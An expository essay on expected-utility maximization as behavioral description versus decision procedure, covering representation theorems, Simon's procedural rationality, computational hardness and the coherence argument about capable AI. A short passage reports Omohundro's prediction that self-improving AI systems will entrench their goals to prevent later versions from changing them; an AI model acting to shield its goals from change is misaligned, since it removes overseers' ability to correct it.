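# Expected-Utility Maximization as a Description of Behavior and as a Decision Procedure

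## What it means to maximize expected utility

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Each possible outcome has a utility, a number that represents how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability. An agent maximizes expected utility when it always chooses an option with the highest expected utility. The agent may be a person, a company or a computer program. Economists use the theory to explain behavior such as buying insurance, philosophers use it to explain what pursuing one's goals rationally requires, and some AI safety researchers expect it to describe how very capable AI systems will behave.

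The label "expected-utility maximizer" has two senses. It can mean either that an agent's choices fit the pattern a maximizer's choices would show, or that the agent actually calculates the expected utility of each option and picks the one with the highest. The difference matters for large decision problems, because computer scientists have strong reasons to think that finding the best option can take longer than any machine could run. It is disputed whether this undermines the claim that an agent is a maximizer in both senses or only in the second.

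### The formula, and three agents that follow it

For an act A that could end in any of the outcomes o₁ to oₙ, the expected utility is

EU(A) = p(o₁)·u(o₁) + p(o₂)·u(o₂) + … + p(oₙ)·u(oₙ)

where p(o) is the probability of an outcome if the agent does A, and u(o) is its utility.

Suppose an agent must choose between a sure sum s and a gamble with even chances of a prize P or nothing, and its utility for money is the square root of the amount. Each extra dollar then matters a little less than the one before, which Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 is generally true of money. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* retells, a rich man, but not a pauper, can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000.

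The sure sum has utility √s, and the gamble has expected utility ½·√P + ½·√0 = ½√P. The agent therefore takes the sure sum when √s > ½√P, which means s > P/4. If the prize is 100, the gamble is worth as much to this agent as a sure 25, even though it pays 50 on average. The agent takes a sure 30 over the gamble, takes the gamble over a sure 20, and may choose either when the sure sum is 25.

Three agents choose in different ways. The first does the calculation above every time. The second uses a lookup table that someone else filled in, with one row for each pair of whole-dollar amounts up to 100, or 10,000 rows. The third divides the prize by four and takes the sure sum if it is larger than the result. This procedure, the quarter rule, uses no utilities, probabilities or square roots.

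Decision theorists call the set of options on offer a menu, and a mapping from menus to choices a choice rule. On these even-chance menus, all three agents have the same choice rule if they break ties the same way, so their choices alone can't distinguish them. An as-if description is a statement that an agent's choices match a maximizer's, whatever process produces them. In this sense all three agents maximize expected utility, but only the first uses expected utility as its decision procedure.

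If the chance of winning rises to 80 percent, the agents no longer behave alike. The gamble's expected utility is now 0.8·√P, so the threshold moves to 0.64P. Given a choice between a sure 30 and a gamble for 100, the calculating agent gambles, because the sure sum has a utility of about 5.5 and the gamble 8. The quarter-rule agent compares 30 with 25 and takes the 30. Under the utility function that fitted all its earlier choices, the gamble it turned down was worth a sure 64. The agent with the table has no row for this menu, and covering every whole-number chance from 1 to 99 percent would take 990,000 rows.

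No smoothly rising utility function for money fits the quarter-rule agent's choices at both even odds and an 80 percent chance. If the agent switches at 25 when the odds are even, the utility of 25 must lie halfway between the utilities of 0 and 100, but if it still switches at 25 when the chance is 80 percent, the utility of 25 must lie four-fifths of the way up. An as-if description therefore always needs a stated domain, and this one holds for even-chance menus but fails just outside them.

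### What the axioms buy

So far, the square-root utilities have been assumed. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive utilities from preferences. They considered preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield various prizes with stated probabilities. They imposed conditions on these preferences that are now usually stated as four axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets them out.

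Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A. An agent that violates transitivity may be open to a money pump, a sequence of trades, each acceptable to it, that leaves it with a sure loss. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, the agent is indifferent between B and some gamble between A and C. Independence requires that if the agent likes B at least as much as A, it still does when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

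Continuity makes it possible to measure utility. If winning nothing has utility 0 and winning 100 dollars has utility 1, the utility of 25 dollars is the chance of winning 100 that the agent considers just as good as a sure 25. For the agent above, that chance is one half, so 25 dollars has utility one half. Repeating this for other amounts gives the square-root curve. Independence implies that adding the same coin toss to two options doesn't change which one the agent prefers. For example, the agent prefers a sure 30 dollars to an even chance of 100. Suppose it gets to choose between them only if a coin lands heads, and wins nothing on tails. Its options are then a 50 percent chance of 30 dollars and a 25 percent chance of 100. If utility is the square root of the dollar amount, their expected utilities are about 2.7 and 2.5, so the agent still prefers the first.

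Critics have challenged every axiom except perhaps transitivity. Many people say they would not accept any chance of death for ten dollars, which looks like a violation of continuity, but they will cross a street, at some small risk of death, to pick up a ten-dollar bill. The best-known counterexample to independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery with a 33 percent chance of $2,500, a 66 percent chance of $2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33 percent chance of $2,500 to a 34 percent chance of $2,400. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first preference requires 0.34·u(2400) to be greater than 0.33·u(2500), and the second requires it to be smaller. No utility function for money can satisfy both conditions, yet many thoughtful people see nothing wrong with holding both preferences.

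Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over a suitably rich set of lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if the agent ranks those lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, as with a temperature scale. Such results are called representation theorems because they show that an agent "can be represented as" an expected-utility maximizer.

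An agent that "can be represented as" maximizing expected utility need not contain a utility function, consult one, or do any arithmetic. The theorist derives the utilities from the agent's preferences. Concluding that the agent really has those utilities requires a further premise, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on normative theories calls the Reality Condition. Several philosophers reject it because the same preferences always admit other representations. In the running example, an agent that values money dollar for dollar but squares every probability makes the same choices between a sure sum s and a probability p of winning P as the square-root maximizer. Both take the sure sum exactly when s is greater than p²P, which is P/4 at even odds and 0.64P at 80 percent. The agent that squares probabilities gives winning and losing a fair toss a weight of one quarter each,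 so its "probabilities" do not add up to one.

The theorem also leaves open whether any real agent could meet the axioms. In *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, Elliott points out that such theorems seem suited to describing only highly idealized agents. These agents have infinitely precise degrees of belief and know every truth that reasoning alone can establish, including the result of any calculation they might need.

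Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given, like those of a roulette wheel. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage dropped that assumption. In his framework, an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, and preferences among acts reveal beliefs as well as desires. Someone who would rather stake a prize on rain than on dry weather must think rain more likely. Preferences can also yield numerical probabilities. If a person with square-root utilities holds a ticket that pays 100 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise, and would swap it for any sure sum above 64 but for nothing less, that person treats rain as 80 percent likely, since √64 is four-fifths of √100. Savage proved that preferences satisfying his axioms fix a single probability function and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. The agent must have preferences over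 every assignment of outcomes to states, including an act that brings everyone bliss even in the state where a meteor kills all humans.

### Simon's two kinds of rationality

Neither theorem describes how long a choice takes or what work goes into it. Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, psychology and computer science, thought that economists had built their discipline on this omission. In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), he named the two things he thought they were conflating substantive and procedural rationality.

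Herbert Simon calls behavior substantively rational when it is "appropriate to the achievement of given goals" under given conditions and constraints. The agent's goals and environment alone determine which behavior is rational in this sense. Behavior is procedurally rational when it is "the outcome of appropriate deliberation", so only the process matters. Barros, in *Herbert A. Simon and the concept of rationality*, describes this as the difference between what the agent chooses and how it chooses.

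In Simon's first example, a shopper who knows the price and composition of each food wants the cheapest diet that supplies enough protein, vitamins and minerals and keeps calories within bounds. There is one substantively rational answer, and a standard method, the simplex algorithm, finds it. An economist can compute that answer to predict what a rational shopper will buy, without considering how the shopper thinks. Someone interested in procedural rationality would instead compare how much work the method takes with how much the alternatives take.

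The two viewpoints are compatible in the diet problem because a good method for solving it exists. Simon's second example is the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. One can in principle find a best tour by checking them all, but 20 cities allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ tours (19 × 18 × 17 and so on down to 1, halved because each loop can run in either direction). A computer that checked a billion tours a second would need almost two years for 20 cities and about ten million years for 25. Much better methods exist, and 20 cities are no trouble today, but the guaranteed running time of the best-known exact methods still multiplies with each added city. Simon concluded that for problems of this type, a theory of rationality has to be a theory of efficient procedures for finding good solutions, and that there is no point in prescribing a best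 solution that nobody can find.

Simon and his colleagues designed a rule for how much a factory should produce in each period, given that unsold stock carries over to the next. They modeled the factory's costs as quadratic, though they did not believe real costs were, because the optimum of a quadratic model is easy to compute and requires only the expected values of the uncertain quantities. The rule is therefore exactly optimal for a slightly inaccurate model. Other practitioners keep a realistic model and stop at the first acceptable answer. Simon called both approaches satisficing, his word for settling on something good enough. He admitted that one can redescribe either as optimization by including a penalty for computation in the objective, an idea close to what later writers call bounded optimality (the property of being the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment).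 But he thought one would still have to devise a workable procedure.

The quarter rule shows that even in a tiny problem, results can be substantively rational without being procedurally rational. On even-chance menus, the rule gives substantively rational results for an agent with square-root utilities. If the agent worked out the threshold once and now reuses it, the results are also procedurally rational, because the agent has deliberated appropriately. They are not procedurally rational if the agent picked up "divide by four" from a stranger and the rule happened to suit its utilities.

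### Description, standard and procedure

Expected utility can be used to describe choices, to judge them, or to make them, and it may work well for one of these purposes but not for another.

Expected-utility maximization has a mixed record at best as a description of people. Simon summarized the laboratory evidence as showing that most subjects conform to the theory when the gambles are simple and transparent enough, but that very small departures from this simplicity produce choices it cannot explain. In one experiment, subjects guessed the next symbol in a random sequence that was 70 percent one symbol and 30 percent another. Always guessing the common symbol is right 70 percent of the time. Subjects instead hunted for patterns and guessed each symbol about as often as it appeared, which is right only 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A successful description could also be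 interpreted in different ways. Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, distinguishes a mentalistic reading, on which utilities and degrees of belief are psychologically real, from a behavioristic one, on which they merely represent preferences. Philosophers tend toward the mentalistic reading and economists toward the behavioristic one.

When expected utility is used as a standard, it applies to the choice and not to the thinking behind it. Joyce (2005) states explicitly in *Decision Theory* that the theory does not propose maximization as a decision procedure. It is a way to assess the choices that procedures produce, and a rational agent need not even have the concept of expected utility. By this standard, the quarter-rule agent chooses correctly at even odds and wrongly at 80 percent, regardless of how much effort the rule saved.

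Thoma notes in *Decision Theory* that expected utility could be a good standard for choices but a bad decision procedure if most agents are poor at working out their expected utilities and do better with simple heuristics. The calculation can also be too long to carry out. Savage wanted a state of the world to include everything that might be relevant to the decision. If thirty yes-or-no questions are relevant, there are 2³⁰ states, and the sum for a single act has more than a billion terms. Real agents solve a smaller version of the problem instead. Thoma reports that Joyce considers this rational insofar as the agent has grounds to believe that the small problem and the full one have the same solution. Thoma suggests that an agent might sometimes reasonably go ahead even when it expects the solutions to differ, if they are close enough and the shortcut saves enough deliberation. This disagreement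 arises only when expected utility serves as a procedure, because the length of the sum doesn't matter to someone who uses it purely as a standard.

### When a problem counts as hard

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how fast the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the length of the input, which is the written description of a particular case, such as a list of distances between cities. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows at most polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. For an input of length n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, or some 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. Doubling the computer's speed lets the 2ⁿ method handle an input only one unit longer in the same time.

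The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that are tractable in this sense. The class NP contains those for which one can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. "Is there a tour shorter than 1,000 miles?" belongs to NP because anyone can add up the length of a proposed tour. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The travelling-salesman problem is NP-hard, while the diet problem, as Simon stated it, is tractable.

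The hardness results that bear on expected utility depend on the assumption that P differs from NP, which implies that NP-hard problems have no fast methods. Nearly all complexity theorists believe this assumption, but the question was still open in early December 2026.

These are also worst-case results. If a problem is NP-hard and P differs from NP, no method is both correct and fast on every input, but many inputs may still be easy. For example, if all the cities lie on a circle, the salesman's shortest route is to go around it. Worst-case and practical performance can differ widely. Mathematicians have built contrived cases on which standard versions of the simplex algorithm take exponentially many steps, but the algorithm is quick on almost everything that comes up in practice.

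Hardness also concerns how the work grows with the size of the problem, not how much work any single size takes. For exactly 20 cities, a big enough lookup table would hold the answer to every case, and an agent that had it would choose perfectly without calculating. But 20 cities have 190 distances between them. Even if each distance could take only ten values, the table would need 10¹⁹⁰ rows, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

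## The argument that capable AI will behave like a maximizer

The representation theorems give no reason to expect that any particular agent will satisfy their axioms. People who expect capable AI systems to choose like maximizers usually add some version of the coherence argument: an agent that violates the axioms will sometimes give up things it values for nothing in return, and the processes that make AI systems capable will also remove such losses.

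In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that self-improvement makes AI systems converge on an architecture that comes from von Neumann's work on microeconomics. In a March 2008 talk on "The Basic AI Drives", published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said that any agent "must behave as if it maximizes the expected utility" of some utility function, or else it is open to exploitation, meaning that it can lose resources without any benefit that it values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave a longer version of the argument for general readers in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017).

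The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, set the argument out step by step. With Bales's names for the first two premises, it runs as follows:

1. Exploitability: for each axiom, an agent that violates it would accept some series of trades that leaves it with a sure loss.
2. Avoidance: sufficiently capable AI systems will not be exploitable in this way.
3. Representation: an agent whose preferences satisfy all the axioms chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility.
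4. Therefore, sufficiently capable AI systems will choose as if they were maximizing expected utility.

Exploitability is a claim about behavior, specifically which trades an agent would accept. Avoidance is a prediction about what training, competition and self-modification do to AI systems. Representation is a theorem. None of the three is about how a system arrives at its choices, so the conclusion isn't either. Bales explicitly reads the conclusion as an as-if claim, reasoning that predicting a system's behavior doesn't require anything stronger.

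Yudkowsky illustrates the same point with a hospital administrator called Robert, who has $100 million to spend and cares only about saving as many lives as he can. Apart from options too big for the budget, Robert's spending will look as if he had put one fixed price on a life. If it didn't, he could save more people by moving money from one use to another. But Robert may find the idea of such a price repugnant, and adjust the budget until he sees no way to improve it. Suppose he funds every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and none that costs more than $600,000, and there are no options in between. Then prices of $510,000 and $590,000 fit his behavior equally well, and he need not have thought of either.

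Omohundro also predicted that AI systems will store their utility functions explicitly. He argued that a system that expects to modify itself has to make its present goals clear, or a later version might pursue different ones. This prediction depends on the need to protect goals, so it could turn out false even if the coherence argument is sound.

### How a money pump works

Omohundro's example of an exploitable agent is someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives an example of circular preferences that involves money. A professor in 1955 is choosing among three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers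 C to A because it pays much more, but prefers B to C and A to B because each gain in prestige costs only a little salary. The dean knows these preferences and charges $20 for every change of contract.

| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (full, $5,000) | C (assistant, $6,000) | $20 |
| 2 | C (assistant, $6,000) | B (associate, $5,500) | $40 |
| 3 | B (associate, $5,500) | A (full, $5,000) | $60 |

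The professor now has the original contract back and $60 less, and the dean can start again. No utility function fits these choices, because C's utility would have to be higher than A's, A's higher than B's, and B's higher than C's.

But a professor who knew the dean's whole plan would escape. The professor would pay to go back to A at the third trade, so accepting the second trade means ending up with A and being $60 poorer, while refusing it means keeping C for $20. Since the professor prefers C to A, the professor should make the first trade and then stop.

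Gustafsson answers with a different series of offers, which works on people because they look ahead. The dean first offers to let the professor keep contract A for $20. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer a free swap from A to B, and if the professor refuses that too, a free swap from A to C. Accepting any offer ends the meeting. The professor reasons backward from the last offer, which would be worth accepting because C is better than A. The middle offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the professor would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A less $20, and the professor likes A enough to pay. The professor therefore pays $20 to keep a contract they could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

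Similar tricks work against people whose preferences violate independence. Someone with preferences like the ones Allais described prefers a sure $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that selects either the sure million or the 90 percent gamble, and starts at the sure million. A fair coin will decide whether the person gets what the switch selects or nothing. Before the toss, the choice is between a 50 percent chance of $1 million and a 45 percent chance of $5 million, so the person pays a penny to move the switch to the gamble. If the person wins the toss, the choice is now between a sure million and a 90 percent gamble, so the person pays a second penny to move the switch back.

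Continuity is the exception, since, as Bales points out, nobody has found a money pump against agents that violate it. The closest case is an agent that would pay a penny to escape a chance of some dreaded outcome, whether that chance is 10 percent, 0.01 percent or smaller still. This behavior may be strange, but the agent gets something it wants for the penny, so there is no sure loss. The claim that violating the axioms makes an agent exploitable is therefore unsupported for one of the four. Bales doesn't think this defeats the argument, since one can adopt continuity as a simplifying assumption or use a formal model that does without it.

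### Where the pressure comes from

A money pump shows what could happen to an incoherent agent. The agent avoids this only if some process removes the incoherence, and Omohundro named several. In an economy, rivals have an incentive to find an agent's inconsistencies and take its money, which pushes the agent to become more consistent. In nature, competing species exploit one another's weaknesses with a similar effect. Both processes work only on weaknesses that a competitor is already exploiting. An AI system that can rewrite itself, by contrast, could look for every possible weakness in its own design. Omohundro expected it to have an incentive to eliminate them all, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". A later restatement of the theory, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), describes any irrationality as an opportunity for self-improvement and predicts that a powerful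 enough system will aim to approximate optimal behavior closely.

Bales doubts that AI systems will necessarily rewrite themselves in this way and bases the argument mainly on how people develop them. Engineers work to make systems more competent, companies keep the systems that perform well and drop the rest, and AI increasingly helps to train other AI. If exploitable behavior makes a system less competent, these practices should make such behavior less common.

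Developers could also train models to be coherent on purpose. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) proposes measuring how incoherent a language model's answers are and using the result as a penalty in training. Suppose a model gives a 60 percent chance of rain tomorrow and a 60 percent chance of no rain. It should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Someone who sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever the weather. The penalty is the guaranteed profit per dollar at stake, which here is 20 cents on two $1 tickets, or 0.1. It is zero exactly when the model's answers are consistent with some probability distribution. Andrews describes similar penalties for incoherence in how a model divides a budget among goods and how it invests under uncertainty.

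The penalties depend only on the model's answers, so a model could reduce them to zero through any internal process. Andrews also warns that a perfectly coherent model could still have terrible goals. Current models still show incoherence that such a penalty could reduce. Among the studies Andrews cites, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) built money pumps that worked against language models, and Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, though substantially fewer when models reasoned more before answering. That decrease is what we would expect if capability and coherence rise together, at least on small test problems.

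### Agents with gaps in their preferences

In February 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, argued against Exploitability in *There are no coherence theorems*. Thornley wrote that for about fifteen years, people concerned with AI risk had been citing theorems saying that any agent that doesn't choose like an expected-utility maximizer is liable to follow a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. According to Thornley, no such theorem exists.

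The post goes through the usual candidates. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem connect axioms with utility functions, and neither involves losses. Dutch book theorems, which concern sets of bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's degrees of belief but not its preferences. The best candidate is the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky had named as the real argument behind his informal demonstrations. It links avoiding dominated strategies to maximizing expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments aren't theorems, because they rest on assumptions about how agents choose. Gustafsson's money pumps against violations of transitivity, independence and continuity also all assume completeness.

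The argument therefore depends heavily on completeness, the requirement that for any two options the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent can violate completeness even though it has to do something when it faces two options. Thornley distinguishes indifference from what philosophers call a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will take whichever pot gets an eleventh. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose after a dollar is added to the egg. If a small improvement doesn't settle the choice, the agent has a preferential gap, and no utility function fits its preferences. Since the agent prefers neither option, their utilities would have to be equal, but then any improvement to one would make its utility higher.

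Gaps in an agent's preferences also seem to expose it to a money pump. Suppose an agent owns the egg, and a trader offers to swap it for the album. The agent has no preference against the swap, so it may accept. The trader then offers to return the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar. If the agent also has no preference between the egg and the album plus a dollar, it may accept again, and it will have paid a dollar to get back its own egg.

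It may accept, but it doesn't have to. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Having given up the egg, the agent will refuse to pay a dollar to get it back, so it keeps the album. The rule doesn't make it act against its preferences here, because it never preferred the egg minus a dollar to the album.

Thornley proves that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can reason backward. Suppose the agent has given up option A and now has to choose between B and C. The rule could make it act against its preferences only if the agent preferred B to C but the rule ruled out B for being worse than A. By transitivity, C would then also be worse than A. Since both remaining options would be worse than A, an agent that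 looks ahead would have kept A.

John Wentworth had earlier suggested that agents with gaps in their preferences should trade only for things they strictly prefer to what they have. An agent that follows this rule never pays to get its own egg back. But if the trader offers the album for the egg, and then the egg plus a dollar for the album, the agent refuses the first trade and never gets the dollar.

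### Replies in defense of completeness

Several readers who commented on Thornley's post thought the title depended on an odd definition, since von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is plainly a theorem about coherence in some sense. One added that hardly anyone believes a powerful AI system must satisfy the axioms in every possible situation, because it could easily violate them in some trivial matter that never comes up. Thornley answered that he was targeting a weaker claim, that every agent that violates the axioms would follow a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. An agent with gaps in its preferences and the right rule for choosing is a counterexample even to that claim.

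In a more substantial reply, Charlie Steiner pointed out that an agent with gaps in its preferences and a memory of its past choices acts, once it has made a choice, as though it had ranked the options all along. After enough trades, it would look to an observer like an agent with complete preferences. Another commenter, Lucius, concluded that this settles the question, because decision theory is only about agents' behavior.

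Steiner's point is correct about behavior after the trades, but it is less useful for predicting behavior before them. Suppose the agent starts with the egg and a dollar and swaps both for the album. It will then refuse to swap the album for the egg alone, as if it ranked the album higher. If it had instead started with the album and a dollar and swapped both for the egg, it would then refuse to swap the egg for the album alone, as if it ranked the egg higher. The same preferences can thus lead an agent to resemble either of two maximizers with opposite tastes, depending on which offer came first. Thornley himself replied to Lucius that the coherence argument needs assumptions about what an agent's preferences are about. An agent that pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla is wasting money if it cares about flavors, but if it cares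 about sequences of trades, it may be getting what it wants, and there is no reason to expect it to change.

Gustafsson had already offered an argument against gaps in which every step is compulsory. It relies on two principles. One, which he calls Decision-Tree Separability, is that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. The other is that an irrational series of choices must contain at least one irrational choice. Suppose the agent swaps the egg for the album, and then swaps the album and a dollar for the egg. This series is irrational because the agent pays for something it could have kept for free, so at least one of the swaps must be irrational. The second swap isn't, because by then the agent can no longer keep the egg for free, and it has no preference between the options that remain. The first swap must therefore be irrational.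 So an agent with gaps is rationally required to avoid swaps of this kind, and Gustafsson uses that requirement to construct a money pump that the agent can't rationally escape.

Thornley's rule violates separability, because it makes the agent's choice depend on something it gave up earlier. Gustafsson regards such dependence as irrational and argues at length against agents that escape money pumps by sticking to a plan. Even if he is right, his conclusion is about what rationality requires, while the coherence argument needs a prediction about what AI systems will do. To support that prediction, his conclusion would have to be supplemented with evidence that capable systems won't let past options influence their choices, and it is hard to see why they wouldn't if doing so saves them money. *Money-Pump Arguments* also says explicitly that its argument against cyclic preferences isn't meant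 to show that they are likely to do harm, and for Gustafsson's purposes it doesn't matter if nobody ever encounters a money pump.

One commenter urged Thornley to count the memory that the rule uses, and to consider agents that can't decline an offer, such as a sheep facing a wolf. Another thought limited resources could instead favor incomplete preferences, since a highly intelligent system might notice that working out complete preferences over all possible trades takes too much effort, and accept gaps in them. Bales, who wants only a model of how AI systems behave, suspects that the money pump against incomplete preferences succeeds for that purpose, but doesn't argue the point in detail.

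### A pressure short of a guarantee

Even if every violation of the axioms were exploitable in principle, Bales thinks capable systems will probably remain exploitable in practice, because full immunity isn't worth what it would take to achieve. An exploitable preference does damage only if someone discovers it and is willing and able to take advantage of it. Someone who wants to cheat an AI system can usually lie to it or threaten it instead, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against either.

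Companies compete fiercely, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, a board of these three prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. This suggests that either such cycles rarely cost companies much, or voting has advantages that make up for the cost.

Immunity also takes effort that could have gone into other abilities, such as a better understanding of the stock market. A system with cyclic preferences may also have reason not to build a coherent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and that its successor would have the same preferences except for preferring A to C. The successor would pay to get A instead of C, which the first system would regard as paying to make things worse.

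Another problem is that the full calculation can be too long to carry out. Bales replies that a coarser description of the world can make it tractable, and that a system that can't match a maximizer exactly may still come close. *AI prediction case study 5* notes that Omohundro himself accepted that real agents can be only approximately rational. Bales ends up with a weaker form of Avoidance, in which development pushes AI systems toward unexploitable behavior, especially in situations that they are likely to meet and that carry a serious risk of exploitation.

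Katja Grace had reached a similar position in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021). Grace holds that coherence arguments reveal a pressure on AI systems to become more coherent, but that for all anyone knows this pressure is often too weak to matter. For it to change a system without outside help, the system has to detect its incoherence, which may be hard if the inconsistency is spread across all of its preferences. The likely loss has to be large enough to deserve attention, and the system has to see that loss as a reason to change and be able to alter its own preferences. Yudkowsky had acknowledged that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, though he added that humans might not notice the remaining circular preferences either.

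When the pressure does have an effect, Grace expects the changes to be small. A system that will trade a red ball for anything from ten to fifteen blue ones, with no consistent rate, will probably settle on about twelve and is unlikely to develop an entirely new goal. It would then behave much as it did before, but with less waste.

### What a complexity result would have to contradict

The coherence argument's conclusion is about which choices a system makes, so proving that the system can't calculate expected utilities fast enough wouldn't refute it. The system might make the same choices by another method, as the quarter-rule agent did. Bales reports an argument, however, that if finding the best option on every menu is intractable, no procedure will give a system the disposition to pick it, because a system with that disposition has in some way solved the problem of finding the best option.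 That argument would threaten the conclusion because it concerns the choices themselves.

This argument is aimed at the strongest version of the coherence argument's conclusion. In that version, a capable AI system picks the option with the highest expected utility, as judged by a single probability function and a single utility function, on every menu it could face within some stated domain. The claim has content only if some utility functions are ruled out, since otherwise some function would fit any behavior. Bales's weaker versions require the system to come close to the highest expected utility, or to reach it only on the menus it is likely to meet. A proof that no fast procedure finds the exact optimum on every menu would contradict the strong version but neither of the weaker ones.

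## The case that complexity limits only the calculation

If an agent can choose like a maximizer without calculating expected utilities, the difficulty of the calculation may be no objection to describing the agent as a maximizer. Economists developed this defense more than twenty years before the theory of NP-hardness, in response to critics who objected that ordinary people don't make such calculations.

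In 1948 Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage used expected utility to explain why the same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets. They proposed a curve of utility against wealth that flattens in some stretches and steepens in others. A person will pay more than the average loss to insure against a small chance of a large loss where the curve flattens, and more than the average winnings for a small chance of a large prize where it steepens.

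Friedman and Savage expected readers to object that nobody consults a "wiggly utility curve" before buying insurance. In their reply, which Starmer (2004) quotes in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*, they claimed only that people behave "as if they calculated and compared expected utilities". They said the only possible test of this claim is whether it predicts the relevant decisions accurately enough, and they weren't sure what it would mean to say that people consciously make the calculation.

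Their best-known example is an expert billiard player. An observer could predict the player's shots very well by supposing that the player knows the formulas for the paths of the balls, judges the angles exactly by eye and calculates instantly. Nobody thinks the player does this, but the predictions should still be good, because someone who couldn't reach roughly the same results wouldn't be an expert.

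### Judging a theory by its predictions

Friedman generalized the argument in a 1953 essay on economic method. One of his examples is the law that a falling body covers ½gt² feet in t seconds, where g is about 32. Physicists derive the formula for a vacuum, where air pressure is zero, but the pressure at sea level is about 15 pounds per square inch. Measuring the pressure doesn't show whether 15 is close enough to zero for the formula to work. It works for a compact ball dropped from a roof, but fails for a feather or for a ball dropped from 30,000 feet. Friedman therefore considered a statement of when the formula works to be part of the theory.

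An as-if theory also needs a reason to expect that its predictions will hold. Leaves grow around a tree as if each one were trying to get as much sunlight as possible, because more of them grow and survive where there is more sun. Friedman explained the behavior of firms similarly. A firm may set its prices by habit or even by chance. If the result is close to what would maximize its expected returns, the firm prospers and expands. If not, it loses resources and needs outside money to survive. Friedman therefore saw little point in asking managers how they set prices, which he compared to asking eighty-year-olds why they have lived so long.

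This kind of selection is weaker than it may look, because firms compete only with one another and not with the best possible firm. If the most profitable plan is too hard for anyone to find, the firm with the best plan that anyone has found will prosper, however far that plan is from the optimum.

Friedman and Savage had made a different argument in 1952, that people find the axioms of expected utility appealing and wouldn't deliberately violate them, which is some reason to think they don't flagrantly violate them in practice. Starmer objects that this infers what people do from what they approve of. The inference requires the premise that people rarely act against principles they endorse. One could support that premise with a theory of how the mind produces choices, but the as-if method was supposed to make such a theory unnecessary. The argument from selection doesn't need the premise,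 because selection acts on behavior directly.

### What Savage conceded

Savage acknowledged that people can plan very little of life with his theory. In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first edition 1954), he imagines a man finishing an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and the sixth may be rotten. The man can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. With three acts and two possible states of the egg, there are only six consequences.

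But if a rotten egg ruins the omelet, the man will have to decide what to do about breakfast. Savage's framework handles this by splitting the first act into several, such as "break it into the bowl, and if that goes wrong, have toast" and "break it into the bowl, and if that goes wrong, take the family to a restaurant". A chain of decisions thus becomes a single choice of a plan. At the extreme, a person would now choose one policy for the rest of their life, detailed enough to cover every possible state of the world. Savage calls that "utterly ridiculous", because the task is nowhere near humanly possible. He adds that people can't even plan a picnic or play a game of chess this way.

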